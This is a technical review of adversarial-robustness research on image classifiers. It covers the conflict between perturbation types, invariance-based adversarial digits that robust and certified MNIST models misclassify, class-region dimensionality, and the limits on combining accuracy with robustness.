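Tramèr and Boneh measured how large the conflict is in practice by training networks on several perturbation sets together. In one version, the network trains on the most damaging attack for each image, and in another, it trains on all of them. The table gives results for the first version. The second column shows the best score one network could reach if there were no conflict, which is the lowest score that any specialised network achieves on its own attack. In the third column, the attacker picks the most damaging type of attack for each image.

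| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling from specialised networks | One network, worst attack | One network, blended attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation/shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation/shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |

In the first three rows, joint training loses 5 to 8 points, far less than expected from the theorem. It also does much better than norm training alone, which left the network with 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose between L-infinity noise and rotation.

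The fourth row shows a much bigger drop, and Tramèr and Boneh trace part of it to a shortcut. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. A network trained at L-infinity radius 0.3 learns first-layer filters that discard pixel values below 0.3, so an attacker inside the ball cannot make a black pixel count as ink. An L1 or L2 attacker may change a few pixels by more than 0.3 and get past the filters. But the filters' output is flat below 0.3, so the slope of the loss, which PGD follows, does not show which pixels to change.

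This makes the network look more robust than it is. At L2 radius 2, the L-infinity-trained network kept 78% accuracy under PGD but only 14% under an attack that uses only the model's predictions. The jointly trained networks learned the same filters, so the attacks used in their training missed many of the errors, and training could not correct them.

The last column of the table shows results against an attacker who blends two types of change, such as half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Blending two norms does hardly more damage than choosing between them. Blending noise with rotation does much more, and lowers the MNIST network's accuracy by another 21 points. Training on a list of perturbation sets therefore doesn't cover their combinations, even though people would usually accept a picture that is both slightly tilted and slightly noisy. Each added set also slows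 training, because it requires a separate attack.

### Pictures far from any photograph

All these changes start from a photograph with a known label. Most possible images are not near any photograph, and the training objective constrains a model's answers to them even less. Reznik and colleagues made the pictures described earlier to test models on such images. They searched for inputs to the image generator that produced pictures one model classified with high probability as, say, a lion, and another with high probability as a container ship. Ten people then judged each picture.

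One model could have done much better than the rest, even though the four had to average 50% agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues simulated human choices that followed one model's predictions, with as much disagreement between people as in the real data. That model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, every model stayed close to 50%. The models matched people only 45% to 55% of the time even on pictures where all ten people agreed, so ambiguous pictures don't explain the result.

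The 17 other robust models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so they do not all differ from people in the same way. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The pictures were chosen because robust models disagree on them, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher.

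Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, wherever they lie. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9, and repeated this to collect a sample. They then estimated how many dimensions the sample occupies with a measure called the participation ratio,

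$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the sample along its j-th principal direction. If the images vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the images it classified as cats with high confidence look like noise to people. For real photographs of a single class, the ratio was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20.

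Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, almost any image must be close to it. They illustrate this with a random image in a space of D dimensions and a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the same space. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0, \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2 ,$$

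where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Moving along the ellipsoid cannot close the gap in those directions, and the average squared gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6. For D = 3,072, this term is about 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions if it is not wide enough to reach the image. In a simulation, the total fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

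The illustration shows why distance should fall as dimension rises, but it does not by itself explain attacks at the usual radius. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change possible in an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. In real networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from a random image to the class region approaches zero as the dimension approaches its maximum.

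Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. For a few classes with especially low ratios, such as horses and dogs, the sampled images began to look like the animal.

This correlation does not prove that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional class regions, and adversarial training might reduce the dimension and increase robustness through separate mechanisms. The cut-off of 0.9 also selects a more extreme part of a robust network's class region, because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them 95% or more. A direct test would be to reduce the dimension without adversarial training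 and check whether robust accuracy rises.

The dimension estimates of 10 and 20 cover only photographs in the dataset. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours or under visible noise, and nobody measured the dimension of that larger set, so the comparison with people is incomplete. The noise images that a network classifies as cats with high confidence are better evidence of a mismatch, because they do not depend on the dimension estimates.

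*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) produces similar images by making large, visible changes to a photograph while keeping the model's answer the same. In a pilot with five people, recognition of altered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 85% to 8% at an L2 distance of 16, though the 8% rests on only 12 judgements. The model's accuracy stayed at 100%. Most of the human answers at that distance were "cannot tell", so these images have mostly lost their label and do not count as invariance adversarial examples, which need a new label. The attack succeeded just as often on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy.

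### Are robust models closer to human vision than ordinary ones?

Several experiments suggest that robust models are closer to human perception than ordinary ones. Gaziv and colleagues, for example, needed a robust network to design small changes that altered what people saw. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study by Golan and colleagues, which used pictures that an ordinary model and a robust one disagreed about, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the robust model. When two robust models disagreed about a picture, people often couldn't recognise it.

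In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied changes that barely affect a network's output. They searched for images that differed as much as possible from a starting image but produced nearly the same output for the starting image's class. They measured the difference in the pixels, in a middle layer of the network or in a deep layer. Then 25 people tried to identify the object from a list of 12 categories.

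People recognised images from an L2-robust network more often than those from an ordinary network, whichever measure the search had used. This supports the claim that adversarial training brings a network's blind spots closer to those of people. The advantage was largest when the search pushed the pixels apart. It shrank when the search pushed the deeper layers apart, where the changes affect things like pose and viewpoint, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier.

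The shrinking advantage may be specific to L2 training. When Tausani and colleagues repeated the search on an L-infinity-robust network, the images from deeper layers were at least as recognisable as the others. However, they measured recognisability with other L-infinity-robust networks, not with human judges.

These findings are compatible with the low agreement that Reznik and colleagues report, because Golan, Gaziv and Tausani and their colleagues compared robust networks with ordinary ones, while Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with people. A robust network can be more human-like than an ordinary one and still disagree with people on a third of the pictures in a hard test.

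## What happens when a model is made robust over too large a ball?

If a norm ball contains images of a second class, training a model to keep its answer throughout the ball teaches it to misclassify those images. Researchers have tested this mainly on handwritten digits, by turning one digit into another without leaving the ball and then comparing people's answers with models' answers.

### Different images, identical outputs

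The work began with networks that had not been trained to be robust. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for images that people would label differently but that produce the same output from a network. Ordinary networks discard information at every layer, which makes it hard to work out which images could have produced a given output. The researchers therefore built an invertible network, which converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can convert those numbers back into the image. On ImageNet, the classifier used 1,000 of these numbers as class scores and ignored the rest. The network got 29.5% of images wrong, about as many as a standard network of the time (30.4% for ResNet-18).

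Combining the class scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and running the network backwards produced a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but its scores for all 1,000 classes were exactly those of the first. A gradient-based search found similar pairs for a standard 152-layer network, so the problem is not specific to invertible networks.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this insensitivity to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy rewards a network for putting enough information about the label into the class scores, but doesn't penalise it for leaving other label information unused. In one test, each training digit had an added pixel whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these digits made no training errors. When the pixel was missing at test time, the error rate was 74% for a standard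 network and 57% for an invertible one, although the digits themselves were as clear as before. The invertible network's error rate was 35% when the loss included an extra term that discourages leaving class information in outputs not used for classification.

These invariance examples are unbounded, meaning the two images may be any distance apart. "The same output" can mean the same values in an inner layer, the same class scores or only the same label. With no limit on distance, whether an error counts as sensitivity or invariance depends only on which image you start from. Suppose a network classifies a picture that looks like a dog as a goose. The picture is a sensitivity example if you start from a correctly classified photograph of the dog, because the network's label has changed and the true label has not, but it is an invariance example if you start from a photograph of a goose.

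In 2019, Jacobsen, Behrmann and three new co-authors added the limit on distance and asked whether training a model to be robust in a norm ball makes it miss changes of class inside that ball. The same five researchers, led by Tramèr, published a fuller study in 2020.

### Why handwritten digits?

Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, because nearly every pixel is black or white and the classes are well separated. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust over balls of substantial size. Many researchers considered robustness on MNIST almost solved, and it was where norm-ball defences were most likely to work well. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on harder datasets once models become strongly robust on them, but the digit experiments can't confirm this prediction.

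A simple defence shows how a model can be robust on MNIST for the wrong reason. It rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the cut-off at 0.5, before classifying the digit. A black pixel stays black unless an attacker raises it by more than 0.5, so the classifier resists nearly every change with an L-infinity size below 0.5. But an attacker can take a 1 and draw the missing strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.45. People see a 4 with some grey strokes. Rounding deletes those strokes, so the classifier receives the same input as before and still outputs "1".

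Adversarial training can produce a similar effect without explicit rounding. A network trained at radius 0.3 learned the first-layer filters described earlier, which discard pixel values below 0.3. These filters would also remove a faint new stroke that people can see.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues designed their attack to make small changes to images that alter what people see. Human labels are expensive, but the attack doesn't depend on any model, so one set of labelled images can be used to test every model.

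The attack starts from a test digit, such as an 8, and collects all training digits of other classes. It rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. These transformations should not change what a digit is, which the researchers checked with people. The attack then picks the transformed digit closest to the test digit. In the paper's example, this is a 3 that lies almost exactly on top of the 8.

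The L0 version then tries to reach the new class with as few pixel changes as possible:

1. It marks every pixel that differs by more than 0.5 between the 8 and the 3. Some of these pixels distinguish the two digits, and others only reflect differences in handwriting.
2. It groups the marked pixels into clusters and applies every possible combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidate images.
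3. It scores each candidate with a generative network, which estimates how plausible the image is as a 3. This saves a person from having to inspect all the candidates.

The selection halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

The L-infinity version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The attack chooses a target digit t and moves each pixel of the original x as far towards it as the radius allows:

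$$x^*_i = x_i + \max\{-\varepsilon, \min\{\varepsilon,\; t_i - x_i\}\}.$$

At a radius of 0.4, a pixel that is black in the original and white in the target rises from 0 to 0.4, and a white pixel that should be black falls from 1 to 0.6, so the remains of the old digit are still brighter than the new strokes. At a radius of 0.3 the gap is larger, with the old strokes at 0.7 and the new ones at 0.3. A convincing change is easiest when the new digit adds strokes but removes few, which may be why the attack always turns a 1 into a 7 or a 4.

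One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the distance limit.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half produced by the attacks. All evaluators agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered digit as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

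| Images | Share that changed class |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The handmade images at radius 0.4 show that most test digits have a convincing digit of another class within that distance. The automated attack had the same limit, so its lower success rate is mainly due to a weaker search.

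Some of the automated rates are probably higher than the 70% rule would give. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues report that 48 of the 100 L0 images met the rule, 34 kept their old label and 18 produced no consensus. For L-infinity at 0.3, 14 met it and 74 kept their label. But the paper's table gives success rates of 55% and 21%. The 2020 text lists 55 successes with the same 34 and 18, for a total of 107 images. Most likely, 55 and 21 count every image whose most common answer was a new label, since both papers used that looser rule to choose images for testing models.

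Each image was also judged only a few times. According to the 2020 paper, 40 people gave 2,000 answers about altered digits, spread over at least 350 images, which is fewer than six answers per image on average. Individual labels are therefore uncertain, but this is very unlikely to explain a rate of 88%, because people read the unaltered digits so consistently.

### How often did models agree with people?

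Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the successful automatically generated images and counted how often each model assigned the new label people had chosen. One was an undefended ResNet-18, and another was built to resist L0 changes. Two were versions of Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate generative model of each digit, and the binary version also reduces pixels to black or white. The last two were adversarially trained, one at L-infinity radius 0.3 and the other at L2 radius 2.

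The table lists this agreement next to the usual robust accuracy, which is measured against the original labels. The L0 attack used to measure robust accuracy could change 25 pixels.

| Model | L0: robust accuracy | L0: agreement | L-inf 0.3: robust accuracy | L-inf 0.3: agreement | L-inf 0.4: robust accuracy | L-inf 0.4: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
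| L0 defence | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| L-infinity training | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| L2 training | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

On all three sets of images, every robust model's labels matched people's labels less often than the undefended model's did. The two models with high robust accuracy at radius 0.3 missed every change of class at that radius. Binary ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at radius 0.4, but it identified the new digit in only 8% of cases.

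All the models did worse on the images at 0.3 than on those at 0.4, although 0.4 allows larger changes. This makes sense because people saw every test image as having changed class, and smaller changes are less likely to alter a model's answer.

The percentages are based on few images: about 55 for L0, 21 for L-infinity at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. At 0.3, one image changes a percentage by almost five points. The gap there between the undefended model and ABS is seven images against three, which could easily be chance, though the gap between seven and none is harder to explain that way.

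Differences between models are also hard to interpret because the models differ in design as well as robustness. The L-infinity-trained network agreed with people on only 56% of the L0 images, even though it has no measurable L0 robustness. The comparison also depends on which undefended model is used. In the 2019 study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity images. The robust models had the same L0 scores as in 2020, so ABS (58%) and the L-infinity-trained network (56%) scored slightly higher than that baseline. A fairer test keeps the network's design fixed and varies only its training.

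### Increasing the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested this by training networks of one design at L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4 and, as a substitute for L0 training, at L1 radii from 0 to 15. In both series, networks trained at larger radii matched human labels less often on the invariance examples.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) independently found the same effect. They tested a network with Mądry and colleagues' design on 100 handmade images that Tramèr's group had released.

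| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Agreement with people on handmade images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.3 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |

Agreement fell by 22 points, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell by only about 4, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain most of the drop in agreement. Rauter and colleagues also asked ten people to label 500 images from the automated attack. They concluded that the algorithm's labels are unreliable, which fits the attack's modest success rates, and used human labels instead.

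Robustness and invariance behave differently beyond the training radius. The next table gives the usual robust accuracy of four of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained.

| Attack | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
| PGD, radius 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

Robust accuracy collapses just outside the training ball. The network trained at radius 0.3 has 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4. Unwanted invariance, where the prediction stays the same although the true class has changed, extends further out. The network trained at 0.2 has almost no robustness at 0.3, but at both 0.3 and 0.4 it makes this error more often than an undefended network does.

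The two findings are compatible. An image is not robust at 0.3 if even one change of that size alters the model's answer. An invariance example needs only one change that alters the true class but not the model's answer. Both kinds of change can exist for a network trained at 0.2.

Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 made more invariance errors than undefended ones. Balls that small contain very few digits of another class, if any, so training did not directly force these errors. A network that learns to ignore small changes seems to ignore some larger ones too. A smaller radius therefore reduces the problem but may not remove it.

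The human results also limit the score a correct classifier could get, because the usual measure counts any change of answer inside the ball as an error, even when the new answer is correct. At radius 0.4, the handmade attack succeeded on 88% of digits, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 12%. At radius 0.3, handmade images succeeded 26% of the time, so the maximum is about 74%.

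The trained networks score 90% and 92% at those radii. A model's robust accuracy can exceed the ceiling only if the model gives wrong answers to some images in the ball. The handmade sample is small, so the ceilings are approximate, but sampling error cannot explain the difference between 12% and 90%.

### A proof about the wrong property

A certificate of robustness doesn't solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified model from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The best digit network in that paper has an error of only 2.17% on unaltered digits. At L-infinity radius 0.4, its verified error is 12.06%, which means a certified accuracy of 87.94% (rounded down to 87% earlier).

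The proof follows ranges of values through the network. Each pixel can take any value within 0.4 of the original, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between lower limits l and upper limits u, and the layer computes weighted sums with weights W and constants b. Its outputs then lie within

$$W\,\frac{u+l}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2},$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first part is the output at the middle of the ranges, and the second is the furthest the output can move from there. The network's activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to both limits gives the limits for the next layer.

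The last step computes the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class. If the lower limit of every difference is above zero, the model assigns the correct class to every image in the ball. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, and the difference between two class scores is 2x − y. Within a radius of 0.4, x is at least 0.5 and y is at most 0.5, so the difference is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the proof succeeds.

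For an ordinary network, these ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. Zhang and colleagues train the network to keep them narrow, and early in training they also use a method that computes tighter limits but takes more computation. The final guarantee is quite precise. A PGD attack with 200 steps found errors on 9.47% of test digits, so the true robust error lies between 9.47% and the guaranteed maximum of 12.06%.

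In all of these calculations, "the correct class" means the label of the original digit. Zhang and colleagues say the original label should have the highest score everywhere in the ball. None of the calculations checks how people would label the other images in the ball.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on all 100 automated images at radius 0.4, including those to which people still gave the original label. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

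We would expect these two agreement rates if the model always repeated the original label. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so the original label was still right for 63% and 12%. The network gave the original label almost every time, as its training and the proof required, so it was not guessing, although Tramèr and colleagues describe the 12% as no better than chance.

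Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof is mathematically correct. The mistake is in the specification, which requires one label for images that people label differently. Better verification would not help, because a network with 100% certified accuracy at radius 0.4 would be wrong on every handmade image that changed class. This problem is hard to detect from the unaltered test digits, since the actual network classifies almost 98% of them correctly.

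### Robust features and over-invariant decisions

One well-known result seems to contradict these findings. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that robust networks are less prone than ordinary ones to treat different-looking images as the same. They studied a network's internal features, meaning the values in the layer just before the class scores. They took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the first until its features were as close as possible to those of the second:

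$$\min_\delta \; \| R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \|_2 ,$$

where R(x) stands for the features of image x.

With an ordinary network, the adjusted image had nearly the same features as the second photograph but still looked like the first. With a network trained to be robust over small L2 balls, it came to resemble the second photograph. The researchers could match the robust network's features closely only when they allowed adjustments far larger than the training radius. It seems that images have similar features in a robust network only if they look similar.

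Tramèr and colleagues reply that the two results concern different things, because theirs covers only a model's final answers within a limited distance. A small example shows how both results can hold. Let the true label be the sign of the first coordinate, as in the earlier two-dimensional task, and suppose an ordinary network computes one feature, the first coordinate plus 100 times the second. The points (0.3, 0) and (−0.7, 0.01) both have a feature value of 0.3, though they are far apart and belong to different classes.

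The point (−0.7, 0.01) is also 0.01 away from (−0.7, 0), whose feature value is −0.7. The network gives two distant points the same feature value because it is so sensitive to the second coordinate that a tiny change there can cancel a large change in the first. The adjusted photographs of Engstrom and colleagues fit this pattern. Each still looks like the first photograph, so it is an ordinary sensitivity example for that photograph as well as an invariance example for the second. Robust training makes the network less sensitive to invisible changes, which removes many of these matches between distant points.

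Now suppose training removes the second coordinate from the feature, leaving only the first, which is all the task needs. If the training ball around (0.3, 0) has radius 0.8, the network must still answer "positive" for every point in it, so it may place its class border at −0.5 instead of 0. It then gives (0.3, 0) and (−0.1, 0) different features but labels both positive, which is wrong for the second point. Good features don't prevent this error, because it comes from where the network draws the border.

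The size of the training ball also matters. Engstrom and colleagues argue that robust training brings features closer to human perception when the changes in the perturbation set don't affect people either. Their L2 balls were small enough for this condition to plausibly hold, but it clearly fails for the MNIST balls of radius 0.4. The low-dimensional class regions that Salvatore and colleagues found in robust CIFAR-10 networks support the same conclusion as the feature experiments, since they also concern images at any distance.

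Experiments on larger photographs mostly support this account, with one complication. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved it step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a dog. They removed from each step the part along the gradient, which is the direction in which the network's confidence changes fastest. After each step, they added a small correction to keep the confidence high. The final image looked almost exactly like the dog, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

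They succeeded with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with one trained for robustness at L-infinity radius 4/255. For the ordinary network, the largest pixel difference between the final image and the dog photograph averaged 0.046, or about 12/255, so the result was essentially an adversarial example for the dog. For the robust network, the average was 0.746, and faint traces of the goose were sometimes visible. By this measure the robust network is less invariant, which agrees with the feature experiments.

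Balasubramanian and colleagues found a complication when they examined the region between such images. They blended each starting photograph, in different proportions, with two of the final images, which looked like two other classes. The ordinary network's average confidence in the starting class was 0.56 over these blends, and the robust network's was 0.83, even though the robust network was less confident about the starting photograph itself (0.88 against 0.99). These blends lie far beyond the training radius. The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes this kind of invariance worse.

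The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from the digit studies. A blend of a goose, a dog and a third object may have no true label, in which case high confidence in "goose" is not clearly an invariance error. The result also did not carry over cleanly to another type of network, the vision transformer DeiT-S. Its average confidence was 0.68 after ordinary training and 0.59 after adversarial training, partly because the robust version was less confident to begin with.

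## Why can a model score well while ignoring what defines the class?

The certified network's errors on redrawn digits do not lower its test accuracy, because the MNIST test set contains no redrawn digits. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered images. People can still read those images, so the true classes include images that the dataset leaves out, and test accuracy does not measure a model's errors on them.

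To score well, an overly robust model has to fit its training data, and what it learns has to work on new test images. Whether it can fit the data depends on how far apart the training examples are.

### How much room is there between training examples?

Suppose a model must give one answer everywhere within radius ε of a certain 3, and another answer everywhere within ε of a certain 8. If the two balls share even one image, the model would have to call that image both a 3 and an 8. The image halfway between two inputs is half their distance from each, so the balls stay apart only if

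$$\|x_i - x_j\| > 2\varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } y_i \neq y_j .$$

When every pair of training examples meets this condition, some function classifies every point in all the balls correctly. Tramèr and colleagues require only that the distance exceed ε, which keeps each example out of the other's ball but lets the balls overlap. At a radius of 0.4, two digits 0.6 apart would meet this weaker condition, but no model can be robust at both because their balls overlap.

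Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in L-infinity on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The last column of the table lists half the distance between the closest two training images of different classes, which is the radius at which the balls around them first touch.

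| Dataset | Radius considered | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Radius at which balls touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

(Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

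The perturbation balls stay apart at all the radii considered. On MNIST they also stay apart at the more common radius of 0.3, but not at 0.4, where at least one pair of training digits is too close for any model to classify both robustly. A few close pairs barely lower a model's robust accuracy, which is why a network trained at 0.4 can still reach 90%.

### Are accuracy and robustness compatible?

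Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the classes are far enough apart. In practice, robust models usually do worse on unaltered images than ordinary ones, and some researchers had argued that this is unavoidable. Suppose inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier in the proof picks the class that has the member nearest to the input. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still picks the right class.

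They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the task itself. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 43.5% of test images, so it was robust mainly on images it had seen. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised one robust network's accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

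The theorem is about whole classes, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets, and extend the conclusion to the underlying distribution only if they assume the data are representative.

Even that distribution is too narrow for an attack that produces images no dataset would contain. In the human study, about a quarter of the handmade digits changed class within a distance of 0.3. Many digits are therefore within 0.3 of an image from another class, even though the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart.

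If the classes of the classifier in the proof consist of the MNIST training digits, any image within 0.3 of a training 3 is at least 0.437 from every training digit of another class, so the classifier calls it a 3 even if someone has redrawn it as a 5. The classifier still gets a perfect robust score on the training digits because the score uses the label of the original digit. This objection is much weaker at small radii, where the balls contain few or no images of other classes, and Yang and colleagues may well be right that better training could produce both accuracy and robustness.

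Zhang and Sun (2024) are more pessimistic in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* because they don't assume that every image has one certain label. For example, a photograph that looks like a cat could show a dog from behind. No classifier can be right about every such image, and the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error. Requiring a classifier to give one answer throughout a ball has the same effect as blurring each class over the width of the ball, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error.

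For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%, while the best method they cite had reached 62.84% by 2023. The exact limit is less certain than the argument, because any such figure depends on how one estimates the unknown class distributions from a finite dataset.

### A task with an overly robust feature

A model can fit overlarge balls because the training examples are far enough apart, but this does not explain why its robustness carries over to new test digits. Tramèr and colleagues infer that datasets must contain overly robust features, which predict the label and persist under large perturbations but do not define the class. They built an artificial task to show how such features arise.

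Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 2 features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{with probability } \frac{1+1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{d}},\, k\right).$$

The oracle's label is the sign of x₁, so x₁ alone defines the class. The feature x₂ is spurious: it may correlate with the class but doesn't define it. The remaining features are weakly predictive of the class and have variance k.

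The number k controls how closely the other features follow the class. Among all inputs that people could label, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual inputs, which Tramèr and colleagues represent by reducing k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time. They also assume that annotators mislabel a small share of the examples, such as 1%.

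The rule "answer with the sign of x₂" gives the true class 99% of the time. Its measured accuracy is about 98%, because it matches the dataset's label when both are right (0.99 × 0.99) or both are wrong (0.01 × 0.01). The paper's lemma gives this accuracy as above 1 − α/2, or 99%, but that bound doesn't account for the mislabelled examples.

Since x₂ is always 1 or −1, L-infinity noise of 0.99 cannot change its sign, and the measured accuracy stays at 98% under any such attack. But x₁ is only 0.5 or −0.5, so noise just above 0.5 can change the true class. The table compares three rules for d = 10,000. The last column shows how well each rule's answers match the true class of the altered input.

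| Rule | Accuracy, no noise | Robust accuracy, radius 0.4 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.99 | Right about the altered input, radius 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At radius 0.4, the correct rule has a robust accuracy one point higher than the spurious rule. At radius 0.99, the correct rule scores 0% and the spurious rule scores 98%. Training at that larger radius would therefore push a model away from the feature that defines the class and towards x₂, while its accuracy on unaltered inputs would fall by only one point.

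Tramèr and colleagues suggest a likely example from MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this count is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8, though it is presumably a very poor one across all the ways people write digits. Because nearly all pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, changing them by 0.4 hardly affects the count.

The certified network is better evidence that overly robust features exist. Its output is a property of the image that predicts the labels of unseen test digits, and on most of them it provably stays the same under changes of up to 0.4. Yet it rarely matches people's labels on the handmade images. This does not show which visible properties the network relies on, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test whether pixel counts are among them.

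### Is the most accurate classifier fragile?

Tramèr and colleagues claim that, on the same task, the most accurate classifier possible on the cleaned data is excessively sensitive, losing all its accuracy under noise proportional to 1/√d, which is tiny when d is large. Their proof assumes that this classifier gives weight to all the features.

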